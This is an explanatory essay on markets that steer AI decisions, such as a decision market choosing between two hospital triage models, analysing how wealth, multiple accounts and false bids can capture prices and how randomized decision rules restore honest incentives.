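# Markets that steer AI decisions, and how rich or well-equipped participants can capture them

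## How markets can steer an AI's decisions, and what capture means

People and software agents can use a market to make a choice together. Participants bet on what they believe or bid for what they want, and the organiser follows a rule that turns the resulting prices into an action. When the action concerns an AI system, the market steers the AI. Researchers have proposed three main arrangements of this kind. In a decision market, traders bet on what would follow from each possible action, and the organiser uses the prices to choose one. In an auction over output, bidders pay to shape what a language model writes. In a compute market, users or their agents bid for processor time, which determines whose AI system runs and how soon.

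Money buys influence in all of these markets, and some participants have far more money than others. How much this inequality matters depends on what the market is supposed to collect.

### A decision market between two triage models

A hospital network wants new software to rank arriving patients by urgency. It will deploy one of two candidates, triage models A and B, for the coming quarter. The network chooses between them with a decision market, open to both people and AI agents, rather than a committee.

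Traders buy and sell shares in model A, each of which pays 1 unit of money if the network deploys A and A meets its accuracy target by the end of the quarter, and nothing if A falls short. Suppose a share sells for 0.60. A nurse who puts A's chance at 0.70 expects to gain 0.10 on each share and has a reason to buy, while someone who puts it at 0.50 has a reason to sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody with money left to stake expects to gain from trading, which is why traders read a price of 0.60 as a probability of 60%.

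The price can also reflect facts that no single trader holds. Each trader sees the price move, guesses what the buyer or seller must have known, and revises their own estimate. This takes some skill. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 1,772 small markets in which three AI agents held private clues to a yes-or-no question. The median price of the right answer was 0.91 overall. It was close to 1 on the two easier kinds of puzzle, 0.73 on a harder kind, and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, on the hardest kind, where agents had to reason more than two steps deep about what the others knew.

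The hospital network will deploy only one model, so nobody will find out how the other would have done. The network therefore cancels every trade in the rejected model's market and returns the money. This refund makes the market in A a conditional prediction market. Its price estimates the chance that A meets the target given that the network picks A, and a trader can bet on A without guessing whether the network will pick it. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe the same set-up in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, with a manager choosing between two developers. A decision market also needs a decision rule. Under the rule "take the action with the highest price", the network deploys A if the closing prices are 0.70 for A and 0.62 for B.

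In a market this small, a nurse who wants to buy may find nobody selling. An automated market maker solves this problem. It is a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade, raising the price a little with each share it sells. The standard design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which has a liquidity parameter called b. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) notes that with a larger b, traders need more capital to move the price. The hospital network sets b at 100 units and opens both markets at 0.50. Moving A from 0.50 to 0.70 takes about 85 shares, for which the buyer pays about 51 units. With b at 1,000, the same move would cost ten times as much.

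The "scoring rule" in the name refers to an older way of paying forecasters. Suppose the network asked one expert for a probability and paid them in proportion to the probability they had given to the actual outcome. An expert who believed 0.70 would do best to report 1, because this raises their expected payment from 0.58 to 0.70 of the maximum. A proper scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes steeply enough that the expert expects to earn most by reporting exactly what they believe.

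The LMSR applies a proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the reported probability, to a sequence of forecasters. Each receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it. The buyer who moved A from 0.50 to 0.70 gains about 34 units if A meets its target and loses about 51 if it does not, which is a good bet if the true chance is 0.70 but a bad one if it is 0.50. When the payments are added together, the intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor's loss does not grow with the number of traders, as Chen, Kash and colleagues show for scoring-rule markets in general. The hospital network can lose at most about 69 units, because the market for the rejected model refunds all its trades.

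### Hanson's case for betting on decisions

The idea of guiding a choice with conditional bets comes from Robin Hanson, then a graduate student at Caltech and later an economist at George Mason University. In *Policy Markets*, posted on 25 April 1996, Hanson asked whether re-electing President Clinton would make war more or less likely. One set of bets on war would be void if Clinton lost and another if he won, and the gap between the two prices would be the market's answer. Listeners reasonably suspect pundits of bias on such questions, and pundits, unlike bettors, lose no money when they are wrong. Anyone could bet, whatever their degrees or their manner on television, and anyone who thought a price was wrong could profit by correcting it.

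Thirty years later, *My Best Idea* (Hanson, 2026) described the proposal as combining two older ideas: speculative markets are good at pooling information, and information is mainly valuable when it bears on a specific decision. Hanson calls the proposal futarchy when it is applied to government. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that every collective decision has to combine values and information, and that only the information half needs replacing. Futarchy therefore leaves the choice of goals alone, as its slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs" suggests. In the hospital example, the network decides that accuracy is the aim, and the traders estimate which model will achieve it.

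Prediction markets have a decent record at plain forecasting. Across five US presidential elections, they were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Conditional markets have less of a track record. Berg and Rietz (2003) describe an early case in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*. In 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets let people trade on each party's vote share given each possible Republican nominee. The Republican Party could have consulted those prices before choosing its nominee.

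Few organisations have tried anything similar since. Dan Schwarz, who runs an AI forecasting company, reviewed about 194,000 markets on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket for Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) and judged 6,797 of them potentially useful. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume was sports betting. The forecasting site Metaculus, which uses no money, has tried conditional questions, but the people meant to use the answers have not done so. Hanson blames office politics for the shortage of trials and says a few have begun in recent years.

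A conditional price can also be a biased estimate of what a choice would cause. If traders expect the network to pick A only after a favourable late test report, they will price A as if the report were favourable. Hanson calls this decision selection bias and, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, treats it as a known and manageable defect.

### Why AI agents, and what else they might bid for

AI agents could ease the shortage of traders. Human traders prefer markets that attract attention, and most would find a market on two triage models boring, but an operator can set an agent to study it at little cost. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose markets in which learning agents also supply the liquidity, gather the evidence and help settle the bets. Their main argument is that an agent that learns by trading learns whatever the payoff rule rewards, so whoever writes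 the rule also chooses what the agent becomes good at. In their simulation, designing these market functions together raised a combined measure of market performance by 79% over tuning each one separately. They offer this result as an illustration and did not test a deployed market.

Some researchers want to use markets to get honest answers from language models. In *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model stated a probability and a second copy argued for moving it, over up to ten judgments. Average accuracy on five tests rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen models. For GPT models, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. This is a market mostly by analogy, because the "trader" model staked nothing and aimed to shift the probability as far as it could. The experiments also assumed good faith on both sides. The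 results therefore give a designer little evidence about how traders with money would behave.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) start from a different problem. Two personal assistants may want the same hotel room or processors for their users, and no central planner could collect and weigh everyone's wishes as fast as the agents act. The researchers argue that prices could do this, perhaps after each user's agent receives an equal budget. Bids in this kind of market express what people want rather than what they predict.

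Auctions over output work the same way. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an airline and a resort that both want to appear in a generated advertisement for Hawaii. Each supplies its own language model and a bid. The system writes the text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, blending the two models' probabilities for the next token with the bids as weights. If the airline bids 3 and the resort bids 1, the airline's model gets three quarters of the weight. As the airline's share of the bids rises, the text changes from an advertisement for the resort to a joint one, and then to one for the airline.

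Compute markets allocate processing capacity among users. Most large AI providers sell priority in two or three fixed price tiers. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users instead bid for their place in the queue when requests exceed capacity. In each bid, users state how much they value moving a request from the back of a batch to the front. The payments make the auction incentive compatible within a single batch, meaning that users do best by bidding honestly.

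Wealth distorts a market in beliefs differently from a market in preferences. Whether model B will meet its target is a matter of fact, so its price can be wrong. If a rich trader pushes the price to 0.90 when B's real chance is 0.60, that trader is overpaying, and better-informed traders can profit by selling. If the network deploys B, the quarter's results will settle the bets. The others may still fail to correct the price, because they may lack the money or be unwilling to take the risk.

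In a queue auction, no later event can show that a bid was mistaken. Harris and colleagues define a user's value as the most that user would pay, which depends on both how badly they need the answer and how much money they have. If a small clinic with an urgent question bids 2 units and a trading firm bids 50 to avoid a short wait, the firm goes first, and the auction has worked as designed. A designer who dislikes that result has to change who holds the money or how much a bid counts. Attracting better-informed bidders, the natural remedy in the hospital's market, would not help the clinic.

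Some decisions are unsuitable for any market. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for letting communities govern AI agents by funding them, excludes weapons and any irreversible physical action because it holds that safety must override what participants want. The hospital network's choice is consequential, but it can switch models next quarter.

### Capture

Capture is a shift in the decision towards one participant's interest or error, caused by resources rather than better information. A rich trader who pushes A's price from 0.70 to 0.80 while B stands at 0.62 has not captured the decision, because A was already ahead. Capture does not require bad intent, since a whale (a participant whose capital is large relative to the whole market) may sincerely overrate B and shift the network's decision towards it.

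Often, though, a trader does have an interest in the decision. Suppose the company that sells B would earn 5,000 units from the contract. This is its outside stake, meaning what it gains or loses from the decision itself, apart from trading profit. With A at 0.70 and B at 0.62, raising B to 0.72 costs about 31 units if nobody trades against the move. Even if the company lost all of that, the loss would be less than 1% of what it would earn from the contract.

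Now suppose the buyer is an engineer with no tie to the company, who has tested B on last winter's admissions and found that it handles children far better than anyone assumed. The engineer spends the same 31 units, and the network again switches to B. In this case the market is working as Hanson intended, so a few people dominating the price is not by itself evidence of capture. Galanis cites a field study of LMSR prediction markets in which informed traders were a small minority, and the markets with informed traders forecast better than those without them.

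One way to tell whether a buyer's knowledge or money moved a price is to ask what the other traders would do if they knew what the buyer knows. Knowledge moved the price if they would accept it, and money moved it if they would want to reverse the move but could not afford to.

Money is the most obvious resource, but a participant can also use multiple accounts. If the network limited each account to 5 units, the company selling B could still spend its 31 units by opening seven accounts, which is called a sybil attack. AI agents make this easier because they are cheap to copy. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of agents a person can run as a source of advantage separate from the quality of each agent and from having access to one at all.

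Computing power is a difficult case because only some of its uses produce real knowledge. An agent that replays a year of admissions through both triage models has learned something, and its trades should count. The same hardware can also be used to react to a public announcement a few milliseconds before everyone else. Chen, Peng and colleagues note that continuous stock exchanges reward this kind of speed, and that competition only makes the race faster. An agent that trades this way takes money from slower traders without telling the hospital anything new. The hardware can also run a thousand copies of one agent that all make the same mistake about B, and to an onlooker they look like a thousand independent opinions.

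The hospital network cannot tell any of this from its records, which would look the same whether the engineer or the company had spent the 31 units, since both buy the same shares at the same prices. The quarter's results help only a little, because a model with a 60% chance of meeting its target will usually meet it, whoever paid to have it chosen.

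## How wealth sets the market price

The hospital network can calculate in advance how far a given sum will move the price of shares in model B, though it cannot tell from its records why somebody bought them. The size of the move depends on who takes the other side of the trade. Other traders bet against a purchase with whatever money they are willing to risk, while an automated market maker sets the price by a fixed formula.

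### The price when traders bet against each other

Suppose first that there is no market maker. A trader who thinks shares in B are too cheap maximises their expected profit by staking everything, but one bad quarter would then ruin them. Economists often assume a more careful trader, the Kelly bettor, who stakes the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than an otherwise identical trader who follows another rule.

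Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derived the price at which such traders stop trading. If the price is π and a trader with wealth w believes the chance is p, the trader stakes the fraction (p − π)/(1 − π) of that wealth. Dividing the stake by the price gives the number of shares they buy:

shares = w × (p − π) / (π × (1 − π))

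When a trader's belief is below the price, the formula gives a negative number, meaning they sell that many shares. Purchases and sales have to match, so the formula's results must add up to zero across all traders. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, so w × (p − π) must also add up to zero. The price that meets this condition is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

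If nine traders with 100 units each put model B's chance at 0.30, and one trader with 900 units puts it at 0.80, the average belief per person is 0.35. But the price is 0.55, because the rich trader owns half of the 1,800 units. At that price, the rich trader stakes 500 units on about 909 shares, and each of the other nine stakes about 45 units on the other side.

The price also depends on how much of their wealth traders are willing to stake. Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who stakes a fifth of it moves the price as if they had a fifth of their wealth. If the nine stake a fifth and the rich trader stakes the full amount, the price rises from 0.55 to 0.72. If nobody minds risk, the price no longer averages the traders' beliefs. Kets, Pennock and colleagues, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom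 of Crowds*, point out that it then depends on how much money lies on each side of it, and may be far from the average belief. If all ten traders staked everything, the price would be 0.50 whether the rich trader believed 0.51 or 0.99.

The formula also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price and learn nothing from it. A trader with half the money in the market would probably notice that each purchase raised the price of the next, and would buy less. But the other nine traders might take a sudden jump in the price as a sign that somebody has information and raise their own estimates, which would give the rich trader more influence than the formula implies.

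### What it costs to move an automated price

With an LMSR market maker, the price depends only on how many shares traders have bought. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, give the standard formulas. Let Y be the number of shares sold so far that pay 1 unit if B meets its target, and N the number that pay 1 unit if it falls short. The cost function is

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and a trader pays the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of a share in B is e^(Y/b) divided by the sum inside the brackets. Together, these two formulas give the capital it takes to raise the price from p₀ to p₁:

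capital = b × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))

Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 with b at 100 costs 91.6 units, which buy about 139 shares. The buyer loses the 91.6 units if B falls short and gains 47.0 if B succeeds. If 0.50 was the right price, the two outcomes are equally likely and the buyer loses 22.3 units on average.

The expected loss is always b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) between the right price and the new one. KL divergence measures how much worse a forecast p₁ does, on average, than the correct probability p₀:

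KL(p₀‖p₁) = p₀ × ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁))

It is zero when the two are equal. For small errors it grows roughly with the square of the gap, so doubling a small error makes it about four times as expensive. Some examples with b at 100:

| Price move | Capital to make the move | Expected loss if the old price was right | Capital to reverse the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 to 0.72 | 30.5 | 2.3 | 15.0 |
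| 0.50 to 0.70 | 51.1 | 8.7 | 33.6 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 91.6 | 22.3 | 47.0 |
| 0.50 to 0.95 | 230.3 | 83.0 | 64.2 |

A trader who corrects the price expects to earn exactly what the first trader expects to lose. After the move to 0.80, a trader who knows that 0.50 is right can expect to make 22.3 units and needs only about half as much capital as the first trader. This is the main reason to think a market in beliefs can withstand a rich participant.

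But the protection is weak in a close contest. The first row of the table shows the move that won the contract for the company selling B in the earlier example. The company's expected loss from that move is only 2.3 units. The reward for correcting the price is the same, which is too little for anyone to run a careful test of triage software.

Even a trader who knows the right price may correct it only part of the way. For example, a single Kelly bettor with 100 units might be sure that the right price is 0.50 when the market price is 0.80. They could afford the 47 units needed to correct the price fully, but that would put nearly half their wealth on an even chance, so they would stop at about 0.66. With 1,000 units, they would bring the price down to 0.53.

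A whale with a sound tip and too much confidence can also push the price well past the true chance at no expected cost. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) gives a general formula for a trader's expected payoff. For the LMSR, it is b times the KL divergence from the true chance to the old price, minus b times the divergence from the true chance to the new price. If B's true chance is 0.66, a trader who pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.80 breaks even on average.

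Raising b makes the price harder to move, but the most the hospital network can lose rises in proportion, from 69 units with b at 100 to 693 with b at 1,000. A different formula would not remove this trade-off. Chen (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, compared a family of market makers with the same worst-case loss. Some were harder to move near even odds and others near the extremes, but none was harder to move everywhere.

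The network will usually pay less than the maximum. Moshrefi and colleagues show that, if the closing price is right, the sponsor's expected loss is b times the KL divergence from the closing price to the opening one. With b at 100, the expected loss is about 19 units for a market that opens at 0.50 and closes at 0.80. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, adds that sponsors can reduce their expected loss by opening at their own best estimate. However, opening at 0.70 instead of 0.50 raises the worst-case loss from 69 units to 120.

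Sponsors can also avoid paying twice for the same information. If the network ran separate markets on B's accuracy with children, its accuracy with adults and every combination of the two, traders could be paid several times for one discovery. Moshrefi and colleagues replayed bets on combinations of events in 83 basketball games. Separate market makers lost $174,050 in total, while a linked design with the same b earned $31. A sponsor could spend such savings on a larger b.

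### What happens to the money afterwards

A rich trader who is wrong loses money, and with it some influence over the next price. In the example of the ten Kelly bettors, if B meets its target, the trader who began with 900 units ends with about 1,309, and each of the other nine ends with about 55. If B falls short, the rich trader has 400 left and each of the others has about 156. Each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability implied by the price. For the rich trader, this ratio is 0.80/0.55 after a success and 0.20/0.45 after a failure. If nobody changes their mind, the next market's price will be 0.66 after a success and 0.41 after a failure.

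This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, applied to traders. Suppose an observer thinks two theories are equally likely, one that puts B's chance of success at 0.80 and one that puts it at 0.30. After B succeeds, the observer should raise the first theory's probability from 50% to 0.5 × 0.80/0.55, or about 73%. The rich trader's share of all the money has also risen from 50% to 73%. The starting balances correspond to the observer's initial opinion, so whoever funds the accounts decides how much each trader's forecast counts before there is any evidence of who is accurate.

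Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held randomly chosen, fixed beliefs about the probability of an event. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth had concentrated among the traders who put its probability at about two thirds, in almost exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes. This shift in wealth adjusted the market price to the outcomes, even though no trader's beliefs changed.

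They also proved a guarantee about the market's log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. For any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the market forecast badly, the market's total log loss exceeds that of any given trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. For an expert who starts with a thousandth of the money, the limit is 6.9. This is negligible when spread over 1,000 bets, but over the four decisions that the hospital network makes in a year, the market could give the actual outcomes, on average, less than a fifth of the probability that the expert gave them.

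Trading losses correct the market price slowly when the better-informed trader starts with little money. Suppose the true chance is 0.60 in every round, and an engineer who knows this has 1% of the money. A trader who believes the chance is 0.80 has the rest. The logarithm of the ratio of their wealth shifts in the engineer's favour by an average of KL(0.60‖0.80), or about 0.105, per round. The engineer needs about 44 rounds to match the other trader's wealth, which is 11 years of quarterly decisions.

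### When the best-informed trader wins

In economics, market selection is the idea that money flows to the traders with the most accurate beliefs until prices reflect their views. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) worked out when this happens in a model where traders can bet on every possible outcome and never change their minds. If all traders are equally patient and exactly one is right, that trader eventually owns nearly everything and the price converges to the truth.

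Patience matters because traders also spend money. In the model, each trader's long-run score is the logarithm of their discount factor (how much they value the next period relative to this one) minus the KL divergence between the truth and their belief. Only traders with the highest score can survive. In the example above, if the trader who wrongly believes 0.80 spent almost nothing, they would drive out a perfectly accurate rival who spent 11% of their wealth each round. An AI agent that paid for data and computing time out of its trading balance could lose out in the same way to one that did no research.

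Selection can also fail when some bets are unavailable. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), by the same two economists, shows that traders' attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. In one of their examples, an overoptimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate the market. A decision market unavoidably has such a gap because it refunds bets on the rejected model, so nobody gains or loses money by being right or wrong about that model.

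Selection can make the price less accurate even when it moves money to the more accurate trader. Once one trader owns nearly everything, the price is that trader's belief and no longer combines different views. Kets and colleagues studied two Kelly bettors with beliefs of 0.30 and 0.80, the same as in the hospital example. If the true chance is above about 0.561, the trader who believes 0.80 is closer to the truth in KL divergence and ends up with all the money. Suppose the true chance is 0.60. The hospital's ten traders begin with a price of 0.55, which is wrong by 0.05. Money then moves to the more accurate side until the price is stuck at 0.80, which is wrong by 0.20.

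The losers' money had been offsetting the winner's error in the market price, and it would be useful again if circumstances changed. After 100 rounds with a true chance of 0.60, the nine who believe the chance is 0.30 would typically have about 1/6,000 of the money. If a change in the hospital's patients then reduced B's true chance to 0.30, the nine would be correct, but they would need about 15 more rounds to regain half the money in the market.

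Smaller bets can make the price more accurate. When Kets and colleagues had both traders stake only 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived in simulations of 100,000 rounds, and the average price late in the run matched the true chance. With a true chance of 0.60, the trader who believed 0.80 held about 60% of the money and the other about 40%, the split at which the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, equals 0.60. The researchers conjectured that this holds in general for very small bets but could not prove it. The price can match the true chance only if that chance lies between the traders' beliefs, and small bets also mean that a rich trader who is wrong loses money more slowly.

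These models overstate the danger because they assume that traders' beliefs are fixed. Blume and Easley note that if every trader learns from results by Bayes' rule, and none has ruled out the truth from the start, their beliefs and the price will all converge to the right probability. Selection then mainly affects how quickly this happens.

### An experiment with AI agents

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested market selection on agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Qian published the predictions and pass marks before the runs. The agents bet on the result of three fair coin flips, which has eight possible values, and each agent saw a clue about part of it. The market was parimutuel, meaning that all stakes went into one pool, and the agents who had backed the right result shared the pool in proportion to their stakes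 on that result.

The first prediction, called the "gap law", was that the difference between two agents' wealth growth rates should equal the difference in how much they know. Both are measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Learning the result of a fair coin flip provides 0.693 nats. Across four arrangements of clues, the largest deviation from the law was 0.0457 nats, just within the limit of 0.05.

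This result is less surprising than it sounds because Qian calculated both quantities from the same probabilities the agents stated, and the law is true by algebra for an agent that reasons perfectly about its clue. The test mainly shows that Opus 4.8 can turn a clue described in words into an accurate probability.

The live market is better evidence about trading. Three agents received readings of the same coin flip. One agent's readings were always right, while the others' were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. In each round, each agent saw a new reading, its own wealth and the previous round's odds before betting. Qian ran the market five times for 40 rounds each. The agent with perfect readings finished with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. The ranking by final wealth matched the ranking by accuracy in four runs, and in the fifth the other two agents tied at zero.

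Every agent had equal weight at the start, so the experiment does not show whether a poor but well-informed agent can overtake a rich one. Under the gap law, an agent with perfect readings and a thousandth of the money would need about 21 rounds to catch a rival whose readings were wrong 10% of the time. This is fast because the difference in knowledge is so large, but few traders will ever know for certain whether a triage model will meet its target.

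In one check that failed, Qian gave two agents identical clues and expected them to finish with nearly equal wealth in at least four of five runs. They did so in only two. In two others the gap was large, and Qian could not score the last because it included a round in which nobody had bet on the right result. The agents tended to bet everything they had, so when chance variation in the model's output led one agent to bet differently from the other and lose, it went permanently bankrupt. A rich agent and a bankrupt one may therefore have known the same things. Qian suggests smaller bets or a minimum balance as a remedy. Neither would make the two agents' views independent, because copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*).

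### Who earns the money on Polymarket

Gains are also highly concentrated on Polymarket, a real exchange. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) examined 588 million trades worth $67 billion in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. Since the start of 2025, more than 100,000 accounts have lost at least $1,000, nearly twice as many as have gained that much, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*. The typical user's stakes are small, with trades averaging $6.50 and a net loss under $2 over six weeks, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026), which followed 11,989 accounts.

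Some evidence suggests that the money goes to people who know more. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts make persistent profits, and that their trades predict both later prices and final outcomes. The other accounts do most of the trading without making prices more accurate. According to LeCompte's summary of the underlying research, which covers 1.72 million accounts, 44% of the skilled traders still qualified as skilled in a separate sample. Election markets on Kalshi show a similar pattern. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 78.7% of the volume and earned a 1.5% return on it, while people who traded only once lost 55.9%.

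But traders can also profit without special knowledge of the outcome. Akey and colleagues found that successful users tend to post standing offers, which less successful users accept, so part of the successful users' income may be a reward for waiting for a taker. Good months predicted further good months only modestly, and the researchers caution that even this may reflect which users stay in the sample. Heavy trading isn't enough to ensure a profit either. Among the most active accounts in Pew's sample, 33% lost over $1,000 in the six weeks and 27% gained that much.

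*Whether Is Not When* (2026) separates profits made by predicting whether an event would happen from those made by predicting when. Among accounts that profited from timing, the top 1% made 80% of the profit. Some of them seemed to have real skill, but once the current price was taken into account, their trades did not help predict whether an event would happen within days. The price may already have reflected their knowledge. The study found almost no accounts with true skill at predicting whether events would happen at all, which is hard to reconcile with Gomez-Cram's informed 3%.

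The money at stake is as concentrated as the profits. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes 79.2% of financial participation on Polymarket to the top 1% of accounts. Only three of the 100 accounts that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several accounts and several people may share one, so the concentration among people could be higher or lower than among accounts.

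None of these studies tests whether traders who got rich betting on one subject are good at predicting another. If the hospital network opened its market to the public, a trader who had made a fortune betting on football could bet all of it on a question about triage software, while an engineer who had tested both models might have only a month's savings to bet.

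## Turning prices into a decision without rewarding false bids

The hospital network deploys whichever model has the higher closing price. This rule can make lying profitable even for a trader with no outside stake, because the network settles only the bets on the model it deploys.

### How a false bid can pay

Suppose model A trades at 0.80, which is its true chance of meeting the target. Model B trades at 0.50, but a trader who has tested it knows that its true chance is 0.75. This trader makes the last trade before the market closes. With b at 100, raising B to 0.75 costs 69.3 units and would earn the trader an average profit of 13.1 units if the network deployed B. But A's price is still higher, so the network deploys A and refunds the trade, and the trader earns nothing for the research.

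The trader can profit from the research by also betting against A. Pushing A's price down to 0.70 takes 13.4 units. B then leads by 0.75 to 0.70, so the network deploys B and the profitable bet on B stands. The bet against A would have lost 2.6 units on average, but the network refunds it. The trader expects to earn 13.1 units, and the hospital gets a model with a 75% chance of meeting its target instead of one with an 80% chance.

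A ban on betting against A would barely help, because the trader could leave A alone and raise B's price to 0.81, which still earns 12.0 units on average. Other traders offer better protection if they have time to react. Someone who bought A back up to 0.80 would expect to earn 2.6 units once the network deployed A, and the false bet would then count. The manipulator therefore does best to wait until the last moment, when others have no time to respond.

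A trader with bad news about a model can profit by getting that model chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, but an expert knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind, whose price was already right, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also falsely claims that wind is certain to fail, the company invests in solar and pays the expert for predicting that solar would probably lose money.

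Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can prevent it if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule that sometimes gives an action no chance of being chosen. In their proof, two traders agree about action A but disagree about action B, and the market's closing prices have ruled B out. Only forecasts about A affect payments, so any given report earns both traders the same amount on average. The same report is therefore best for both traders, but it can't be honest for both because they disagree about B.

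### Random choices and scaled payments

The same researchers found a way to make honest bidding profitable. The network gives every model some chance of deployment, draws one at random, and divides the payments on that model by the chance it had. Suppose the leading model has a 95% chance and the trailing model has 5%. If the draw selects the trailing model, the network multiplies all gains and losses on it by 20.

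If the trader who knows about B corrects B's price and leaves A alone, B has a 5% chance of deployment and the trader's expected profit is 0.05 × 20 × 13.1 = 13.1 units. If they also push A's price below B's, B's chance rises to 95%, but the payments on B shrink in proportion, so the bet on B is still worth 13.1 units. The false bet on A now has a 5% chance of counting, at 20 times the stakes, and loses 2.6 units on average. Lying therefore reduces the trader's expected profit from 13.1 units to 10.5.

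The same cancellation happens for any number of actions. If d is the chance of an action, a trader's expected payment is the sum, over all actions, of

d × (1/d) × (expected improvement in the score for that action)

The two terms in d cancel, leaving what the trader would earn in separate prediction markets that all settled. A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy in each of those markets, so honest reporting is also the best strategy here. Chen and colleagues compare the network to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly if every question might be graded and the rarely graded ones are worth more points.

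Traders do not need to know in advance how likely each model is to be chosen. The network can set these chances based on the closing prices, as long as traders trust that none of them will be zero.

The guarantee covers traders who consider each trade by itself, but someone who trades several times may mislead the others early on and profit from correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market. Chen and colleagues also note that known results on how such markets pool information carry over when traders' clues about A give no information about B. It is not known when those results also hold for related clues, which would be common in a hospital, since a hard winter would affect both models.

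### Who can afford the larger bets

The first drawback of this method is that the network must sometimes deploy the model it thinks is worse. With A at 0.80 and B at 0.75, a 5% chance of picking B lowers the chance of meeting the target by only a quarter of a percentage point. But if B were dangerous, the network might refuse to follow the draw, and traders who expected this would have no reason to be honest about B. Hudson (2024) makes this objection in *Joint Scoring Rules* and adds that the payments require people to know the exact probability they give to each action, which they may not.

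The second drawback is that bets become larger. Raising B from 0.50 to 0.75 normally puts 69.3 units at risk. With payments multiplied by 20, the trader could lose 1,386 units, and the network would need to hold that much as a deposit to be sure of collecting it. The network's maximum loss also rises from 69 units to 1,386. At a 1% chance it would be 6,931, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero, as Chen and colleagues showed in their earlier paper. That paper proposes that a decision maker pick the leading action as often as its budget allows. Lowering b from 100 to 5 would bring the network's maximum loss back to 69 units, but the trader's expected profit for correcting B would fall from 13.1 units to 0.65.

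*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a version in which traders buy ordinary shares and can never lose more than they pay for them. Each share in B pays 20 units, instead of 1, if the network draws B and B meets its target. The trader's 69.3 units buy about 110 shares, which could pay almost 2,200 units. But the network no longer refunds bets on the rejected model, so the trader loses the full 69.3 units 96% of the time. The expected profit is still 13.1 units.

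The table compares these arrangements for a trader who raises B's price from 0.50 to 0.75 when B has a 5% chance of deployment. The last row is for a Kelly bettor, a careful trader.

| | Refunds, ordinary payments | Refunds, payments × 20 | Prepaid shares, payments × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B deployed, meets target | +40.5 | +811 | +2,128 |
| B deployed, misses target | −69.3 | −1,386 | −69.3 |
| B not deployed | 0 | 0 | −69.3 |
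| Expected profit | 0.65 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Price at which a Kelly bettor with 1,000 units stops | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The theorem assumes that traders care only about average profit, and the last row shows how much this assumption matters. With ordinary payments, a careful trader with 1,000 units would move B's price most of the way to its true chance. With payments multiplied by 20 and refunds, the same trader would need 20,000 units to move it as far. Prepaid shares remove the need for a large deposit, but a careful trader buys even fewer of them because each now has a small chance of a large payout. So although the method removes a reason to lie, it makes the price of the less likely model depend more on rich traders and on those who don't mind risk.

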